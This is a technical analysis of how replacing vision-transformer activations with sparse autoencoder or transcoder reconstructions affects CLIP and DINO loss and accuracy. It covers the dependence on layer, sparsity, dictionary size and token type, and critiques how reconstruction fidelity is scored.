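Splicing lowers the typical probability of the right answer by about 9% at layer 0 and by two-thirds at layer 1, yet layer 1's score is one percentage point higher. This happens because the score compares the spliced loss with the loss when the MLP's output is zeroed. CLIP still performs fairly well without the MLP at layer 0 but very badly without the one at layer 1, so almost any reconstruction at layer 1 looks good by comparison. If splicing had raised the loss at layer 0 by 1.107, as it did at layer 1, layer 0's score would have been −19%.

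Random guessing is a more consistent baseline than zeroing because its loss is the same at either layer. If these losses cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that loss is 6.908, and the SAEs preserve 97% and 68% of the original model's improvement over guessing. A loss of 16.3 is much worse than guessing, so CLIP without that MLP assigns high probability to wrong classes.

### The loss that never moved

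The 100% scores that Joseph and colleagues report for Top-K SAEs on the residual stream have a stranger cause, since the loss is 6.762 with and without the reconstruction at all eleven layers. The missing scale factor probably accounts for the value itself. Plain cosines differ so little that

loss ≈ ln(1000) − (cosine with the correct class − average cosine over all classes).

If the loss is computed from plain cosine similarities over 1,000 classes, a loss of 6.762 means that the correct class's similarity is 0.146 above the average, which is plausible for CLIP. The SAEs on the MLP outputs must have been evaluated differently, because their loss reaches 16.3 and the maximum under this calculation is 8.91.

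The missing scale can't explain why the final image vector didn't change either. Joseph and colleagues report a cosine of 1.0 between the final vectors with and without the SAE at all eleven layers. Replacing only the MLP output at layer 1, with an SAE that explained 82% of the variance, lowered that cosine to 0.897. Most of the residual stream reconstructions were worse than that one, so it is hard to believe that replacing the whole stream had no effect.

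The reconstruction may never have reached the output. Zeroing the activation raised the loss to 6.908, so the code could alter the model at these layers. Perhaps the evaluation added the reconstruction error back, in which case the 100% is a score for the original model. The paper's steering experiments provide some evidence for this. The original model classified faces as male or female with 92.78% accuracy. Switching off random features of the Top-K SAEs with 64 active features left accuracy at exactly 92.78% at all twelve layers in one version of the test, and changed it by at most 0.14 points in the other. Such steady accuracy would be surprising if the model had been running on reconstructions that were missing a fifth or more of the variance at most layers. This is an inference from the published numbers, and a rerun that printed the accuracy and the final vectors would settle it.

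## How does the penalty change with layer, dictionary size, sparsity and tokens?

No study seems to have varied an SAE's layer, dictionary size or sparsity and measured the resulting change in a vision transformer's accuracy. The published sweeps report loss values instead of accuracy, and a literature search found no scaling law for the accuracy penalty in vision transformers. Accuracy figures exist for transcoders, a related kind of network, but they depend heavily on which tokens and how many layers the researcher replaces.

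### Sparsity

Joseph and colleagues ran the most detailed sparsity sweep, training SAEs on the MLP outputs of the first six layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 with four L1 weights. The table gives their results for the highest and lowest weights, with layers counted from zero.

| Layer | L0 at weight 0.0001 | Loss increase | L0 at weight 0.00001 | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0.089 | 598 | 0.016 |
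| 1 | 250 | 1.107 | 1,479 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 294 | 0.130 | 1,939 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 417 | 0.082 | 1,978 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 406 | 0.072 | 1,975 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 368 | 0.061 | 1,841 | 0.003 |

At every layer, more active features bring the loss closer to the original. At layer 5, the loss increase shrinks about twentyfold as the number of active features grows fivefold to 1,841. But that many features is hardly a sparse description of an activation with only 768 numbers. Among the layer 5 SAEs with fewer than 768 active features, the best has 507 and raises the loss by 0.049, only slightly less than the 0.061 increase with 368.

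Vision SAEs often have a high L0. In the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues report 500 or more per patch for CLIP ViT-B/32, against 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 small at a comparable explained variance. One of their explanations is that ViT-B/32 cuts an image into about 50 tokens while GPT-2 handles 1,024, so each image token may have to carry more of the input. Another is that researchers adapted the training methods from language models. Some features in their Top-K SAEs still responded to several unrelated things at k = 64 or 128, so they suspect that vision needs a higher k.

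The training method probably accounts for part of the difference. For the CLS token after CLIP's last layer, Prisma's L1-trained SAE explains 65% of the variance with 386 active features, while its Top-K SAE explains 84% with only 64. The L1 SAE raises the loss by 0.023 and the Top-K SAE lowers it by 0.004, while guessing would raise it by only 0.146. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) explained 90% of the variance of ViT-B/16's patch tokens with about 30 active features. It did not splice the reconstructions into the model, and doing so at the layer it studied would not have changed zero-shot accuracy, because CLIP uses only the CLS token after its last layer.

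### Layer

In the table above, every SAE in a column has the same L1 weight, but the L0 at the higher weight ranges from 57 to 417. Differences down the column therefore reflect both layer and sparsity. The full sweep includes two intermediate weights, which allow a comparison using one SAE per layer with roughly similar L0.

| Layer | L0 | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 593 | 0.482 |
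| 2 | 691 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 573 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 560 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 507 | 0.049 |

Layer 1 is the outlier, with 30 times the loss increase of layer 0 at almost the same L0. CLIP depends unusually heavily on the layer 1 MLP. Prisma's transcoders for CLIP also harm performance most at layer 1, although the layer 1 transcoder also has the fewest active features. Layers 2 to 5 differ little.

Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on all tokens at four places in the residual stream of ViT-B/16, with the same L1 weight each time. They count layers from one.

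| Layer | L0 | Mean squared error | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 243 | 0.0005 | not reported |
| 5 | 299 | 0.0007 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 182 | 0.0010 | −0.029 |
| 11 | 149 | 0.0025 | −0.077 |

The loss improves more in later layers, but the later SAEs are also sparser and have larger errors. The improvement is a poor guide to accuracy, because accuracy fell by 3.43 points at layer 11 even though the loss improved. Accuracy could have fallen by a similar amount at layer 5, where the loss was unchanged.

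These results also cannot be combined with the MLP sweep to rank the layers. An SAE on an MLP's output replaces only what that MLP adds to the residual stream, so a bad reconstruction leaves what earlier layers added intact, while an SAE on the residual stream replaces that as well. The two sweeps also use different versions of CLIP and compute the loss differently.

Prisma has SAEs for all 12 layers of ViT-B/32's residual stream. Inserting them barely changes the model's loss, so the cosine similarity between the final image vectors with and without the SAE is more informative. When Joseph and colleagues replaced all tokens using L1-trained SAEs, this similarity was 0.988 at layer 0, 0.997 at layers 4 and 5, and 0.987 at layers 10 and 11. It was lowest at layer 2, at 0.960, but the SAE there is also the sparsest, with an L0 of 718 compared with 1,111 to 2,068 at the other layers, and an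 equally sparse SAE might have done as badly at any other layer.

The same problem appears in Prisma's results for DINO, which are the closest available to DINOv2.

| Layer | L0 | Explained variance | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 507 | 98% | +0.051 |
| 1 | 549 | 95% | +0.113 |
| 2 | 812 | 95% | +0.121 |
| 3 | 989 | 95% | +0.077 |
| 4 | 876 | 99% | −0.002 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 98% | −0.010 |
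| 6 | 962 | 99% | −0.013 |
| 7 | 1,086 | 98% | −0.016 |
| 8 | 530 | 90% | +0.093 |
| 9 | 1,105 | 99% | +0.009 |
| 10 | 835 | 99% | −0.001 |
| 11 | 1,085 | 99% | +0.026 |

Layer 8 may look fragile because its SAE has half as many active features as those at neighbouring layers and leaves several times as much variance unexplained. The increases at layers 2 and 3 are harder to attribute to sparsity, because the SAEs there have about as many active features as the later ones. They still explain less of the variance, so DINO's early layers may be harder to reconstruct. The SAEs at every layer except 0, 1 and 8 have more than 768 active features, the number of dimensions in the activation.

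### Dictionary size

Lim and colleagues tried three dictionary sizes on the CLS token of CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Expansion factor | L0 | Mean squared error | Original loss | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36 | 0.0028 | 1.859 | 1.690 |
| 64 | 29 | 0.0026 | 1.859 | 1.702 |
| 128 | 28 | 0.0025 | 1.816 | 1.689 |

They give the layer as 11 both for these runs and for Fry's SAE. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, so layer 11 would be near the middle, but Fry's SAE was near the end, so the label is probably a mistake.

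Quadrupling the dictionary cut the squared error by about a tenth, with slightly fewer active features, but the loss with reconstructions spliced in shows no clear trend. Relative to each run's own baseline, the improvement in loss shrank from 0.169 to 0.127. This could be a real effect, because the original model's loss is higher and a more faithful reconstruction should bring the loss back towards it. But across the whole sweep, the original model's loss varies by as much as the improvement itself. Turning off a training aid that revives unused features also changed the improvement more than quadrupling the dictionary did, from 0.157 to 0.090.

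Gao and colleagues found a smooth relation between dictionary size and loss in language models when they held sparsity fixed. A similar relation may hold in vision models, but three runs with a drifting baseline are too few to detect it.

### Tokens and the number of layers replaced

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy using transcoders rather than SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active features, so it can replace the MLP. The transcoders had 12,288 features per layer, with 128 active on each token, and were trained on images from the dataset later used for testing.

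The original CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 80.42% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The results below use a separate transcoder for each replaced layer.

| Layers replaced | Accuracy, CLS token only (%) | Accuracy, all tokens (%) | Penalty, all tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 (10 to 11) | 80.84 | 80.74 | −0.32 |
| Last 5 (7 to 11) | 80.48 | 80.02 | 0.40 |
| Last 9 (3 to 11) | 80.38 | 76.54 | 3.88 |
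| All 12 (0 to 11) | 80.46 | 70.10 | 10.32 |

The small gains are probably noise. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.02 points, which suggests a test set of 5,000 images, where a gain of 0.32 points is only 16 images. The losses in the lower rows are far too large to be noise. They also grow faster as the replacement extends to earlier layers. Layers 7 to 9 each add about 0.2 points to the loss, layers 3 to 6 about 0.9 each, and layers 0 to 2 about 2.1 each.

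Errors in the early layers do more harm because every later layer builds on them. Write x for a token's original vector, x′ for the altered one, and T for the transcoder. If both vectors are taken just before the MLP and normalisation is left out, the error after the MLP is

(x′ − x) + [T(x′) − T(x)] + [T(x) − MLP(x)].

The first term is the token's existing error, which the residual stream carries forward. The middle term appears because the transcoder now receives an input unlike those it was trained on. The last term is the transcoder's error on a normal input, and it is the only term that training reduces. Attention then spreads the errors, since each token at the next layer takes in information from all the others. This happens to an error from layer 0 eleven more times, but never to an error from layer 11.

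It is unclear how much of the 10-point penalty comes from the early layers themselves. Chatzoudis and colleagues always replaced every MLP from a starting layer to the end, so errors from the early layers also fed into later transcoders that had never been trained on them. Replacing only the MLPs in layers 0 to 2 would separate the two effects.

Replacing the CLS token at every layer barely reduces accuracy. The patch tokens still go through the original MLPs, so the CLS token can keep collecting nearly correct information from them through attention. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest another reason for cross-layer transcoders, which predict each MLP's output from features at that layer and all earlier ones. The CLS token's final reconstruction then draws on many layers, so a mistake at any one of them may matter less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the separate transcoders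 in the table use only one layer each and do just as well.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while some of its predictions change. On CIFAR-100, replacing the CLS token's MLP outputs with cross-layer transcoders at all 12 layers raised accuracy by 0.07 points but changed 10.4% of the predictions. Replacing the patch tokens' outputs in the last five layers raised accuracy by 0.05 points and changed 15% of the predictions. In both cases, the new mistakes and the new correct answers nearly cancelled out. These changes matter to a researcher who wants to use the altered model to explain individual decisions of the original, even when the penalty is zero.

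### Smaller patches

ViT-B/16 loses much less accuracy. The available figures are for cross-layer transcoders, which did slightly worse than separate transcoders when they replaced all tokens at all 12 layers of ViT-B/32. The penalties below are for replacing all tokens on ImageNet-100.

| Layers replaced | ViT-B/32 (points) | ViT-B/16 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Last 5 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
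| Last 9 | 5.06 | 1.70 |
| All 12 | 11.52 | 3.40 |

The transcoders left 5.5% of the variance unexplained in ViT-B/16 and 10% in ViT-B/32, which fits the view of Chatzoudis and colleagues that smaller patches produce simpler activations. But ViT-B/16 has four times as many patches, and the transcoders used 128 active features per token, so they had about four times as many active features to describe the same image. A fairer comparison would give both models the same number of active features per image.

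The rule for choosing the active features made an even larger difference. With all tokens replaced at all layers of ViT-B/16, the penalty was 1.22 points when each feature had its own learned threshold, 3.40 with the usual Top-K rule, and 13.56 with a Top-K rule that also keeps strongly negative values. The threshold version has no fixed L0, so some of its advantage may come from using more features.

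### What carries over to SAEs

The size of these penalties can't be assumed to hold for SAEs. Splicing in an SAE usually replaces activations at only one layer, rather than chaining twelve approximations. But an SAE on the residual stream replaces the whole vector, while a transcoder replaces only what one MLP adds to it.

For the same reason, the finding that late layers are safe does not carry over either. In Prisma's Top-K SAEs for the CLS token, the cosine similarity between the final image vectors with and without the replacement is 0.99998 when the replacement happens at layer 0, 0.979 at layer 10 and 0.949 at layer 11. The CLS token initially contains little that the model could not collect again from the patches, but by the end it contains the information the model uses for its output, and no layers remain to restore what the SAE lost. This fits PatchSAE's drop in accuracy, which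 occurred with one layer remaining.

Early patch tokens probably matter for SAEs as they do for transcoders, because errors from either spread through attention in the same way. Patches should matter much less near the end of the encoder. Lim and colleagues trained one SAE on only the CLS token of ViT-B/16 and another on all tokens, both at layer 11. The loss fell by 0.082 with the first and 0.077 with the second, so replacing 196 extra tokens made almost no difference. These figures measure only loss. A direct test of the early layers would splice an all-token SAE into layer 2 or 3 and measure accuracy.

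### High-norm patch tokens

A few patch tokens in large vision transformers have vectors with much larger norms than the rest. These outlier tokens usually appear in plain background areas and seem to hold information about the whole image rather than their own patch. Ro and colleagues measured how well their SAEs reconstruct these tokens.

| Model | Variance unexplained, all tokens | Variance unexplained, outliers | L0, all tokens | L0, outliers |
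|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 9.9% | 2.1% | 30 | 13 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 17.6% | 4.2% | 29 | 14 |
| DINOv2 base | 3.9% | 0.1% | 29 | 7 |
| DINOv2 large | 11.5% | 0.1% | 30 | 15 |

The outlier tokens have large norms and are easy to reconstruct, so they may make the SAE seem to reconstruct the other tokens better than it does, as huge activations can in language models. In DINOv2 base, the average cosine between a token and its reconstruction is 0.911. For a token with that cosine, the error is at least 1 − 0.911², or 17%, of its squared norm, far more than the 3.9% of variance left unexplained overall.

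If these reconstructions replaced the activations in DINOv2, most of the damage would probably come from ordinary patches. A transformer layer normalises each token before processing it, so the vector's direction matters more than its length, and the outliers keep their direction almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.999. However, the CLS token attends strongly to outliers, so even small errors in them could have an effect.

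Ro and colleagues also removed groups of SAE features from the patch tokens and trained a new linear classifier on what was left. In CLIP ViT-B/16, removing the features that respond mainly to outliers raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.82% to 75.54%, while removing the others lowered it to 64.86%. That fits the idea that ordinary patches matter more, but in the higher-resolution version of ViT-L/14, removing either group raised accuracy. Ro and colleagues kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the activations and retrained the classifier each time, so these figures don't measure the accuracy penalty.
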